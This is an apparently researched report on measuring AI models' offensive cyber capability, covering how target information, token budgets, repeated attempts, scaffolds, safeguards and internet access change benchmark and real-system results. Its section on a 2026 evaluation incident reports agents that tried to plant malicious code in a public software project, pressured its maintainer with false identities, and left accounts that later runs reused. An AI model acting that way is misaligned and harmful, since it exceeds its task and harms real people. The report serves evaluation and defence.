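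RangeBench measures capability, not uplift, because no people took part. The 40 points that Kimi-K3 gained between L0 and L2 show how much the extra information helped the model. A human attacker would also do better with a list of vulnerabilities and a set of passwords, but might gain more or less than 40 points.

### Telling an agent about one flaw

Researchers had been varying what they told models in simpler tests for two years before RangeBench. An early study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 real one-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that are already public but that the target's owner has not yet fixed. With the public description of the flaw, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without it, the agent exploited one (7%).

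Without a description, Fang and colleagues' agent correctly identified the flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. Finding the flaw was therefore not the only obstacle, although the researchers concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. The description may also have helped with the attack itself, by explaining how the flaw worked or by giving the agent something precise to search for on the web. Similarly, in RangeBench, the information at L2 helped more after the entry machine than before it.

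In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. They call the condition with a description "one-day" and the condition without one "zero-day". "Zero-day" normally means a flaw unknown to the software's maker, but both conditions used the same public flaws, so a model in the "zero-day" condition might still have remembered them.

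The published results conflict. Zhu and colleagues' introduction gives 13% as the best success rate with a description, while their results section gives 25% with a description and 13% without. A table of past results in *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later study of security agents, lists 12.5% with and 10% without. The description roughly doubled success according to the results section, but made a difference of only one task in 40 according to the table. *CyberEvolver* also reports that a later audit found faults in the original evaluation, so it used a revised version of the benchmark. CVE-Bench's original figures are therefore poor evidence about the size of the effect.

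CVE-Bench shows that giving an agent more information can sometimes hurt its performance. One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without a description of the flaw than with one. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that, without a description, it had found and exploited easier flaws than the ones described. Those flaws counted because CVE-Bench gives credit for any attack that achieves one of eight goals, such as reading a protected file. A benchmark that accepted only the described flaw would have scored the same attacks as failures.

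Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, do score agents on a specific flaw. Their benchmark has 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, and the agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. There are four levels of information:

- **Level 0:** the source code of the vulnerable version.
- **Level 1:** the same, plus a short description of the flaw.
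- **Level 2:** the same as level 1, plus a record of where in the code the crash happens.
- **Level 3:** the same as level 2, plus the repair and the repaired code.

An agent running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and about 9.4% at level 1, and did much better again at levels 2 and 3. The description added at level 1 nearly tripled the success rate, though its median length was only 24 words. Memory doesn't seem to explain the level 0 result, because the agent also succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. That was five of 142, however, which is too few to be sure.

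The level 0 score probably understates the agent's ability to find flaws. The agent could look for any vulnerability in the code, but it scored only if it found the one Wang and colleagues had chosen. When they ran agents on current versions of 431 projects without a target flaw, GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22. An agent that finds only a few per cent of chosen flaws can therefore still find new ones in real software, because an attacker can search many programs and needs only one flaw in each.

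CyberGym's lowest level is still a white-box test, since the agent can read all the source code. An outsider attacking a company's private software wouldn't have the source code. The benchmark also only requires the agent to trigger a crash, which is well short of a working attack on a network. "Level 0" in CyberGym and "L0" in RangeBench therefore mean different things, so comparing their scores would not make sense.

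In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They varied how much they told the agents, using four levels: nothing about the flaw, its general category, the category plus the title of the original report, and the full report. With up to three attempts per task, success rates ranged from 0% to 12.5% with no information and from 32.5% to 67.5% with the full report.

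Unlike in RangeBench, the ranking of the agents changed with the amount of information they were given. OpenAI's Codex agent with the o3 model ranked first of the eight with no information but fourth with the full report, when an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first. Codex's lead with no information was 5 tasks to 2, so the change may be luck. If it is real, finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate skills, and a developer that tested only one of them could misjudge which model is more dangerous.

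### Newer systems depend less on being told

The models in these studies are old, and AI systems have since become much better at finding flaws without hints. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that detected 44 of 46 vulnerabilities (96%) from BountyBench's projects, compared with 20% for the best other result its developers knew of. The 96% isn't directly comparable to the 12.5% from Zhang and colleagues, because they required a working exploit and this system only had to produce a report that matched the known flaw. The figure also doesn't show how many false alarms came with the 44 correct reports. Even so, someone with the source code may no longer gain much from a hint about where a flaw is.

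*ExploitGym* (2026) gives an agent a vulnerability and asks it to turn the flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times. Agents often got in through a different vulnerability from the one they had been given, so those agents were not relying heavily on what they had been told.

Newer benchmarks have begun to require models to find flaws themselves. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), the successor to CyberGym, has 920 vulnerabilities and covers every step from discovering a flaw to repairing it. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.3-Codex on the version of CVE-Bench without descriptions or source code. This is consistent with a prediction by Zhang and colleagues that tests with full information would become too easy first, leaving tests with little information to tell strong models apart.

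Finding a route through a network is a different task from finding flaws in source code, though. The models tested on RangeBench are more recent than those in the 2024 and 2025 studies and still did badly at L0, but they are weaker than the best models of late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached its objective in all 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy range without a map, credentials or a list of flaws, although a misconfiguration meant it did not have to get past the perimeter. It would be worth running the strongest models on RangeBench. If they succeeded almost as often at L0 as at L2, lack of information would no longer be what limits them on networks of this kind.

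### What a failure with little information means

Limited-information tests include the search that a real outsider has to do, and leaving out that search can change the result a lot. Using Kimi-K3's L2 result to estimate its chance of success against an unfamiliar network would overstate that chance by a factor of more than three, even if the network were as weak as those in RangeBench.

Even L0 makes the attack easier, because it provides an address that is certain to lead to a vulnerable machine and every network has a complete route to the goal. A real outsider who starts with only a company's name must have a lower chance of success, unless the company has many ways in.

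The main objection is that many attackers, such as former employees and buyers of stolen passwords, start with more than L0 provides, so a test at that level would understate what a model could do for them. How much this matters depends on how common they are. If 20% of attackers had the equivalent of L2 and the rest had L0, Kimi-K3's average success on RangeBench's networks would be:

0.2 × 55.7% + 0.8 × 15.4% ≈ 23.5%

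If half of the attackers had L2, the overall success rate would be about 36%. The benchmark gives the two success rates, but the proportions would have to come from evidence about real attackers.

Few real attackers would match L2 exactly, however. Each RangeBench level includes everything in the level below it, but a former employee may know the layout and have an old password without having a list of vulnerabilities. Basing levels on particular kinds of attacker would make the results easier to apply, but would require testing more conditions.

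A model may also fail at L0 because it has too little time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so all 12 of its successes would have counted as failures under RangeBench's one-hour limit. A one-hour test can therefore miss an ability completely, and the risk is greatest when the model has to search for its own route. The networks differ, so Astra's results don't show that Kimi-K3 would have succeeded with more time.

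*AgentCyberRange* offers more direct evidence that extra attempts can make up for missing information. Without hints, GPT-5.5 solved 28.2% of the web tasks and 43.9% of the network tasks in at least one of three attempts. With hints about the weaknesses, it solved an average of 33.0% and 46.3% per attempt. An attacker who can retry can therefore get much of the benefit of L2 without having the information.

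More attempts don't fix every kind of failure. *AgentCyberRange* found that the main cause of failure on the web tasks was too little exploration. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. An agent that always stays near the starting page will miss the same deep flaws on every attempt, so it may need a different search method as well as more time.

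Attackers can also make up for missing information by running an agent repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues point out that there are fewer than 1,000 general categories of software flaw, so someone who doesn't know the category could run the agent once for each. In BountyBench, agents told the category found flaws worth $18,705 in rewards, compared with $9,700 for agents told nothing. On a network, one run might produce a map that the attacker gives to the next, so an attack that started at L0 would continue at L1. RAND saw something similar when one model used the progress another had left on a target. A benchmark that starts every run from nothing doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by building on earlier runs.

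### What a test with full information can settle

Telling the model everything makes a failure easier to interpret. If a model is given the target, the flaw and the password and still can't complete the attack, the problem is probably in the execution. These tests also cost less to run, because the model spends less time searching. However, success shows only that the model can follow an attack path that someone else has found.

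A model that fails with full information would probably also fail with less, so such a failure, like a poor CTF score, helps to rule out a dangerous ability. A model that succeeds with almost no information would probably do at least as well for a better-informed attacker, so the limited test is a good way to show that the ability exists. Results are harder to interpret when a model succeeds with full information but fails with little, as Kimi-K3 did on most of the RangeBench networks it could complete at L2. A developer can't treat that result as safe, because the model might have needed only more time or something an attacker can buy.

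Both inferences depend on the assumption that more information never hurts, but AutoGPT did worse on CVE-Bench when given more information. A model may focus on the flaw it has been told about and miss an easier one. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving credit for any route to the goal and telling the model that other routes are allowed.

A sensible experiment would start by giving the model full information and, if it succeeds, repeat the test with less and less until it fails. The point of failure shows what an attacker would have to supply. For the models in RangeBench, that is usually something in the step from L1 to L2. A company that wanted to make such attacks harder would gain little from hiding its network diagram, and more from protecting its passwords and repairing known flaws. Repairing flaws would also help against an attacker who found them unaided.

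### Varying information and AI help together

These benchmarks have no human participants, so they can't measure how information changes uplift. The trials with people varied who had AI but told everyone in a given trial the same things about the targets. No published trial appears to vary both AI access and information. The trial by Yu and colleagues comes closest, with people working with and without an agent and the agent also working alone, but every participant had the same limited information.

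A trial that varied both AI access and the amount of information would need four groups, one for each combination of AI or no AI and little or much information. The table shows two ways the trial could turn out. The first row uses Yu and colleagues' results for internal machines, and the other rows are invented.

| Information | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point only | 15% | 65% | 50 points |
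| Full information, if AI replaces information | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
| Full information, if AI makes information more useful | 25% | 95% | 70 points |

In the first scenario, full information adds 30 points for someone without AI but only 15 for someone with it, because the AI already finds much of what the information would have revealed. Keeping network details secret would then protect a company less than it used to. In the second, information adds 10 points without AI and 30 with it. A leaked list of vulnerabilities would then become more dangerous as AI spread, and a trial with limited information would understate the uplift for anyone who had such a list. RangeBench can't distinguish these scenarios, because a model could do far better at L2 than at L0 in either one.

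The quantity to estimate is the difference between the two uplifts:

interaction = uplift with full information − uplift with little information

The interaction is −15 points in the first scenario and +20 in the second. Estimating it takes many more people than estimating a single uplift, because it combines the uncertainty of all four groups. Detecting the 15-point interaction with 80% power would take about 266 people per group, or more than 1,000 in total. A trial with about 150 people, roughly the size of RAND's, could reliably detect only an interaction of around 40 points or more.

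Researchers could need fewer participants if each person attacked several networks, with a different combination of AI and information each time. Each participant would then serve as their own comparison, although the order would have to vary so that practice didn't distort the results. Measuring how many stages people complete, instead of only whether they finish, would also provide more evidence from each attempt.

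Testing unaided people once at both information levels, and then testing only the agents, would be much cheaper, but it would miss what people tell the agent. Yu and colleagues classified 196 of the 1,131 interventions in their trial as giving the agent information. Someone who recognises a piece of software or remembers an earlier result can tell the agent, which then has more information than the testers provided. A crossed trial would have to record these exchanges. Otherwise, a group meant to have little information could have much more by the end of the day, and the trial would underestimate how much the starting information matters.

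## How budgets, tools and safeguards change the result

A model's score depends partly on how much the tester tells it about the target. It also depends on how much text the tester lets the model process, how many attempts it gets, which software surrounds it, whether its safeguards are on and whether it can reach the internet. Evaluators call these choices elicitation because they determine how much of a model's ability the test draws out. With poor elicitation, a model may fail at an attack it could have completed with a larger budget or better tools.

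### Token budgets

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to give models large budgets. Models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly cost more without succeeding more often. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, found that the newest models succeeded more often when given larger budgets.

AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Larger budgets helped newer models more than older ones. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely and can't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

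As in AISI's tests of multi-step attacks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two figures, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points:

5 + 5.4 × log₂(50 / 2) ≈ 30

At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. A single attempt with a large budget is still affordable. At AISI's limit, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per attempt. Testing becomes expensive when it requires many attempts. Running all 96 tasks in AISI's suite five times at $10 per attempt would cost $4,800 for one model in one configuration.

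AISI later tested larger budgets on other kinds of work. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two collections of software engineering tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%. But on HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can do this at many steps of a cyberattack, for example by seeing whether a login worked.

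*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. Larger budgets raised success on the Cybench CTFs, though unevenly, but did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best defensive score but spent less than some competitors. Larger budgets may therefore help attackers more than defenders, although one benchmark of each kind is weak evidence.

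Longer tasks also need larger token budgets. For 78 of its own CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. When the human time doubled, the minimum number of tokens rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Models finished The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens.

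### What a capped score measures

An evaluator who has recorded a long run can work out what a shorter one would have shown, by checking how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. *Beyond Success Rate* considers this the most credible way to study budgets, because the model, the task and the run stay the same and only the cap changes. If S(B) is the share of runs that succeed within B tokens, then for any smaller budget B₁ and larger budget B₂:

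S(B₁) ≤ S(B₂)

A score at a fixed token budget is a lower bound on what the same set-up could achieve with more tokens, because any attempt that succeeds within the smaller budget would also succeed within a larger one. The bound is probably close to the model's limit if the success rate stopped rising well before the cap, but the limit could be much higher if the rate was still rising at the cap.

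This holds only for the set-up the evaluator tested. A capped score can still overstate what the model would achieve on a network with defenders, and a few lucky runs can overstate its success rate. An agent that knows its cap may also plan differently, so a short run may not match the beginning of a long one.

Low token caps are still useful because they keep tests affordable and make new results comparable with old ones. If earlier models were tested with 2.5 million tokens per task and a new model is tested with 50 million, some of the apparent progress will come from the larger budget. AISI found that this change alone raised one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a sixfold increase. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, that much progress would take about a year.

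The token cap affects how newer models compare with older ones, even when every model gets the same cap. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so a low cap hides some of their progress. They also solve some tasks with fewer tokens, so a higher score at a low cap may only mean that a model is more efficient, not that it can solve harder tasks. An evaluator can get results for both a low and a high cap by running the new model at the high cap and counting how many tasks it had solved by each limit.

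Irregular proposes choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose attempts costing $1 succeed 2% of the time, those costing $4 succeed 20%, and those costing $10 succeed 25%. The costs per success are $50, $20 and $40. The cost per success falls at first because very short attempts almost never succeed, then rises because the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong.

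AISI suggests using the budget at which this cost is lowest, to get the most from an evaluation without overspending. Results there are a good guide to whether an attack would be cheap enough to attract criminals, but they can understate what a model can do, since the success rate in the example is still rising beyond that budget. An evaluator worried about attacks by a well-funded government would need to test the larger budget too.

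### Repeated attempts

For an attacker who can retry, a 30% chance of success per run makes at least one success in ten independent runs very likely:

1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The early repeats raise the chance of success most. The second run adds 21 percentage points, while the tenth adds about 1. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) also found diminishing returns on three collections of CTFs in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*.

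Published scores often count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k. Wei and colleagues list the values of k used in earlier work, including system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. The last column of this table shows how much the choice of k matters for a task that a model solves in 10% of attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

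| Evaluation | Attempts (k) | Chance that the task counts as solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original Cybench study | 3 | 27% |
| UK and US government test of OpenAI's o1 | 10 | 65% |
| OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini | 12 | 72% |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 96% |

The same model could get a low score under the first rule and a nearly perfect one under the last. The estimates can also be very noisy for any single task. OpenAI calculated its 12-attempt figures from 16 runs per task, so a task the model never solves scores 0%, while a task it solves once scores 75%. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise. Publishing the success rate per run as well would let readers make their own comparisons.

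Whether a real attacker gets ten attempts depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from those that retain the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program can keep a copy on their own computer and start over as often as they like. A company's login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and the company may then start watching more closely. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker gets only one attempt at a target that can't be reset.

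That assumption is too strict for many real networks, whose owners may not notice a failed attack. Suppose again that each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, but that each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the owner, who then shuts the attacker out permanently. An attacker allowed up to ten attempts will succeed about 80% of the time. If the chance of an alert is 50%, the success rate falls to about 46%, still well above the 30% for a single attempt.

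The attacker's purpose matters too. A criminal who only wants money can try ten similar companies once each and doesn't care which attempt succeeds, while a spy who needs one company's designs has no substitute target. Cost is unlikely to stop either, since ten runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would total less than $1,700.

A tester with a fixed number of tokens also has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones, and the choice can change the result. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use the same total as one attempt of 100 million, but on The Last Ones all ten would have failed, because no model finished with fewer than 30 million. On a set of short puzzles, the extra attempts might reveal more.

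### Scaffolds and tools

Changing the scaffold around a model can affect its score more than switching to a newer generation of models. Peng and colleagues found a twofold difference between scaffolds running the same model, and an earlier study on simulated networks found a much larger difference.

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They counted a network as a success if the attacker obtained at least one important machine or set of data. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks with the best existing scaffold they tried, and on 37 with their own scaffold, Incalmo.

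With Incalmo, the model decides what to do next, and software written with expert knowledge handles the details. Some of the skill in the 37 successes therefore came from the researchers, so the result measures the model and the software together. Singer and colleagues found that the choice of model wasn't critical, and that even smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on most of the networks.

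The size of the improvement may not carry over to real networks. In 2025, Anthropic, which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon University, described an earlier version that fully compromised 5 of 10 networks and partly compromised 4 more. It noted that the researchers had built some of the tools with those networks in mind, and that the networks had no active defences. A scaffold built partly for these networks could do worse on others.

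Later models depended less on the specialised toolkit. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only standard tools, succeeded in 2 of 5 trials on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Without the toolkit, it still couldn't make meaningful progress on 5 of the 9 networks tested. The benefit of such a toolkit therefore depends on the model, and a measurement made with one generation may not apply to the next.

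Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber services, ranks 18 models in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) by the average of two scores. One is for finding flaws in software, and the other is for progress through an attack on a defended test network. The firm gave the models no scaffold beyond a way to issue commands, to isolate their own ability. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then gave Sonnet an attack scaffold and reports that, with it, Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos.

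The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a gap of 67 points. But Booz Allen published no score for the scaffolded run, and the claim may concern only the attack on the network. Without a scaffold, Sonnet 5 scored 27 for the attack and 0 for finding flaws. If the scaffold had raised its attack score to Mythos's 86 and left its score for finding flaws at 0, Sonnet's average would have been 43, enough for fourth place but far below 80.

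The comparison was also uneven, because Sonnet had a scaffold and Mythos didn't. With the same scaffold, Mythos might have regained the lead, or it might have gained little because it was already near the top of the scale. The result is good reason to doubt that ranking models without scaffolds predicts which systems are most dangerous, but it doesn't establish a new ranking.

The Next Web points out that Booz Allen released its ranking alongside a product for disrupting attacks by AI agents. The firm benefits if customers are alarmed, which makes the missing score more of a problem. But Singer and colleagues' results also support its general conclusion that evaluators should test the whole system as well as the model.

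The best scaffold depends on the purpose of the test. Giving every model the same simple scaffold makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the models, although the scaffold may suit one of them better. Someone estimating the danger from a particular model should instead use the best scaffold an attacker could plausibly obtain, even if this makes the result harder to compare with others.

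### Tests with the safeguards off

Tests that count refusals as failures, as RangeBench does, can make a model look much less skilled than it is. If a model refuses half of its runs and completes the attack in 80% of the rest, its recorded success rate is 40%.

Long attacks give a model more opportunities to refuse. Suppose each step of a 32-step attack has a 5% chance of producing a refusal that ends the run. Even a model that never failed for any other reason would finish only 19% of the time:

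0.95³² ≈ 0.19

Developers sometimes let trusted testers switch off part of a model's safeguards. AISI, for example, can test models without the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous use. These tests estimate what the model could do for someone who had got past those filters or stolen the model.

"Safeguards off" can refer to several settings. Switching off a filter doesn't undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, so the model may still decline some tasks. A developer can also provide a version trained to refuse less. If testers name the safeguards they removed and count the remaining refusals, readers can more easily judge how close the score is to the model's underlying ability.

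Researchers without special access can't always run such tests. Singer and colleagues could not evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5 or its "o" series of models because the public service's safeguards blocked the attacks. Independent studies therefore tend to have more evidence about models that comply than about models that refuse, regardless of which are more capable.

Refusals have also affected Booz Allen's ranking. In its October 2026 update, which covers 30 models, Booz Allen (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks where the firm lacked privileged access. If refusals score zero for the attack, a model that refused every time could get at most 50 points overall, even if it found every flaw. A low rank may therefore reflect a model's safeguards rather than its skill.

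Scores that include refusals are still useful to defenders. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers, came seventh in the updated ranking. Its developer can't monitor or block what those users do with it. A more capable model that refuses to attack may be less of an immediate threat than GLM-5.3-Flash, at least until someone gets past its safeguards or obtains a version without them.

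Whether a model refuses a task also depends on how the tester sets it up. In Booz Allen's tests, OpenAI's general model refused a task that involved avoiding detection, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. A refusal in one configuration is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse in another.

Running the same test with and without safeguards measures how much protection they provide. If a model succeeded 80% of the time without safeguards and 10% with them, the safeguards would have prevented most of the attacks in that test. But the 10% applies only to the requests the tester made. A persistent attacker might try many others, so a fair test of safeguards needs people trying to get past them.

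### Internet access and the 2026 incident

To imitate the conditions of a real attack, AISI gave agents access to the open internet in its cyber range tests, with the developers' classifiers switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of the agents then acted against real people and organisations.

The incident occurred in July 2026, during an evaluation of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the test environment.

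Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't reliable misconduct rates for the two models, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. This influence also matters for measuring capability, because calculations like the one for ten attempts assume that each run starts fresh.

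AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work after it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. Another tester had a similar problem. OpenAI reports that Irregular had meant to isolate some of its CTF-style tests from the internet, but a misconfiguration let models get online.

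Cutting off the internet makes a test safer, but an offline test can't measure how well an agent researches a company in public sources, learns about flaws disclosed after its training ended, or finds tools it lacks. This matters most in tests that give the agent little information about the target, because searching public sources is one way an outsider can learn about it.

Testers can restore some of these abilities in a closed environment, for example by supplying documentation, standard tools and simulated employees. But by choosing what to supply, they tell the agent something about what it will need. An agent with a small library of relevant documents doesn't have to find them among millions of irrelevant ones.

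The published evidence doesn't show how much an offline test understates a model's ability. Lee and colleagues experimented with web search, but copied flags could explain almost all of the gain. A better experiment would use new tasks with no published solutions and compare agents without internet access to agents with closely controlled access.

### What testers should disclose, and why failures are hard to interpret

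AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time so that readers can tell a weak model from a restricted test. Readers also need to know the number of attempts and the rule for combining them, the scaffold and tools, the state of the safeguards, the number of refusals, the degree of internet access and the information level. Booz Allen repeated each test but does not report the number of repeats or the budget, so readers cannot tell how much of Sonnet 5's low score came from working without a scaffold and how much came from other limits.

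Details of the test setup matter most when a model fails. An agent that never finds a way into a network may have needed more tokens, a better scaffold or more information about the target, and the record of the run could look much the same in each case.

Varying the time limit and the information together would help separate these explanations. The first row of this table is close to Kimi-K3's results on RangeBench, which had a one-hour limit. The other two rows are invented.

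| Time allowed | Little information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 15% | 55% |
| Ten hours, if time was the main obstacle | 50% | 60% |
| Ten hours, if missing information was the main obstacle | 18% | 60% |

In the second row, nine extra hours make up for most of the missing information, so an outsider would mainly need more time and a larger budget. In the third row, the extra time barely helps, so an outsider would need to get the information from somewhere else. The one-hour results are the same in both rows, so a one-hour test alone can't show which case applies.

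Testing only the limited-information condition with more time would take fewer runs, and would at least show whether the success rate was still rising at the original time limit. Reading the transcripts can also help, and AISI has released a tool, Transect, that lets evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. But evaluators usually have to rerun the agent to find out what it would have done under a different setting.

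Some failures come from errors in the test setup rather than from the model's ability or the information it was meant to have. In some runs of the July evaluation, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly concluded that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI is now adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

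## Tests on real systems and evidence from real attacks

AISI built its tasks, so it can check that an agent is able to solve them. That check isn't possible on an up-to-date phone or database, because nobody knows whether it contains a flaw that an attacker could use.

Evaluators have moved to real products partly because recent models' scores on the older single-task tests were mostly near the maximum, as Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports. A model tested on a current product with no planted flaw is also less likely to remember the answer, and it gets no hint that a weakness exists. AISI's Zero Energy range had no planted attack route either, but AISI built that network for testing.

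### FrontierCyber

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests models on real phones, routers, databases, browsers and hosted services. Each challenge sets an objective, such as reading a protected file, and fixes the model's starting position, tools, information and budget. Irregular doesn't plant a flaw or tell the model where to look, and it leaves the product's normal defences on when the test environment allows it. The model proves it succeeded by recovering a flag, as in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest.

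Fixing the objective and the starting position makes the test repeatable. Wang and colleagues let agents search freely through 431 software projects, and the agents found real flaws. But once those flaws are public, researchers cannot use them to test how well the next model finds new ones.

Irregular compared two OpenAI models on 226 challenges, which it had sorted into four tiers of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

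| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. One reason may be that the tiers are predictions, which Irregular makes before any model attempts the challenges. It bases them on factors such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code, and how many steps an attack would probably take. A product that looks easy on these measures may have no usable flaw, while a well-protected one may have a careless mistake that nobody has noticed.

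Chance could also produce this pattern. Irregular doesn't give the size of each tier, but 40 Easy, 110 Medium, 70 Hard and 6 Elite challenges would fit the published totals. With those sizes, the standard error of the difference between Sol's Easy and Hard scores would be about 7 percentage points, more than twice the observed difference of 3. Chance could easily explain Astra's 9-point gap between Hard and Medium too, but almost certainly not its 33-point gap between Easy and Medium, so the predictions do contain some information. Sol may have been too weak to show this, if the few challenges it solved had unusually accessible flaws, whatever their tier.

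The score of zero on Elite challenges is weaker evidence than it looks. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals allow at most about 30 Elite challenges, and possibly far fewer. If there were only six, a model that solves 39% of such challenges on average would still fail all six about 5% of the time.

Because some challenges may be impossible, 38% on FrontierCyber is not comparable to 38% on a set of CTFs. Irregular records partial progress to learn more from failures. For example, it installs an app with a distinctive name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to get the names of the phone's other apps, so a model that obtains the name while attacking through the browser has probably found a real flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

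The products also change as their makers repair flaws, so Irregular compares models only on the same snapshot, a frozen set of challenges and software versions. It adds that the runs should happen at the same time, because a frozen challenge gets easier once someone publishes the flaw. Irregular tested Astra and Sol on the same snapshot but doesn't give the dates of the runs. If Astra's runs came later, newly public information could explain some of its lead, though it seems unlikely to explain a jump from 34 challenges to 86.

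Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also took control of a process inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines such a break-in. Astra would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox in an ordinary installation. This is consistent with Irregular's conclusion that the model's success did not extend to fully hardened targets.

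Only some FrontierCyber challenges test the model as an outsider. Others start it inside an app on the phone or on the same network as the target, or have it build a working attack on an old version of a product with a known flaw. The published scores combine all the challenges, so they don't show how well Astra did when it started with the least access and information.

### Professionals and agents on a university network

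A large organisation almost certainly has a way in, even though a single product may not, so the attacker's difficulty is finding it. If each of 8,000 machines had a 0.1% chance of an exploitable flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one machine had such a flaw would be 99.97%.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared people with agents on the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in use. The Stanford-led team had permission to test the networks. Ten professionals each worked for up to 10 hours. The team also ran six existing agents and its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to several others and a separate module checks their reports.

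People and agents started with nearly the same things: the permitted ranges of network addresses, a connection to the private part of the network, and an account with a student's level of access. Nobody gave them a map of the network or a list of its weaknesses. Because they began with this access, the test resembles an attack by a student, or by someone who has stolen a student's password, more than an attack by a complete outsider.

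Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding on its severity and the technical skill it required. This table's figures for the average professional are calculated from the individual results.

| | Reports | Share valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 97% | 61.2 | about $60 |
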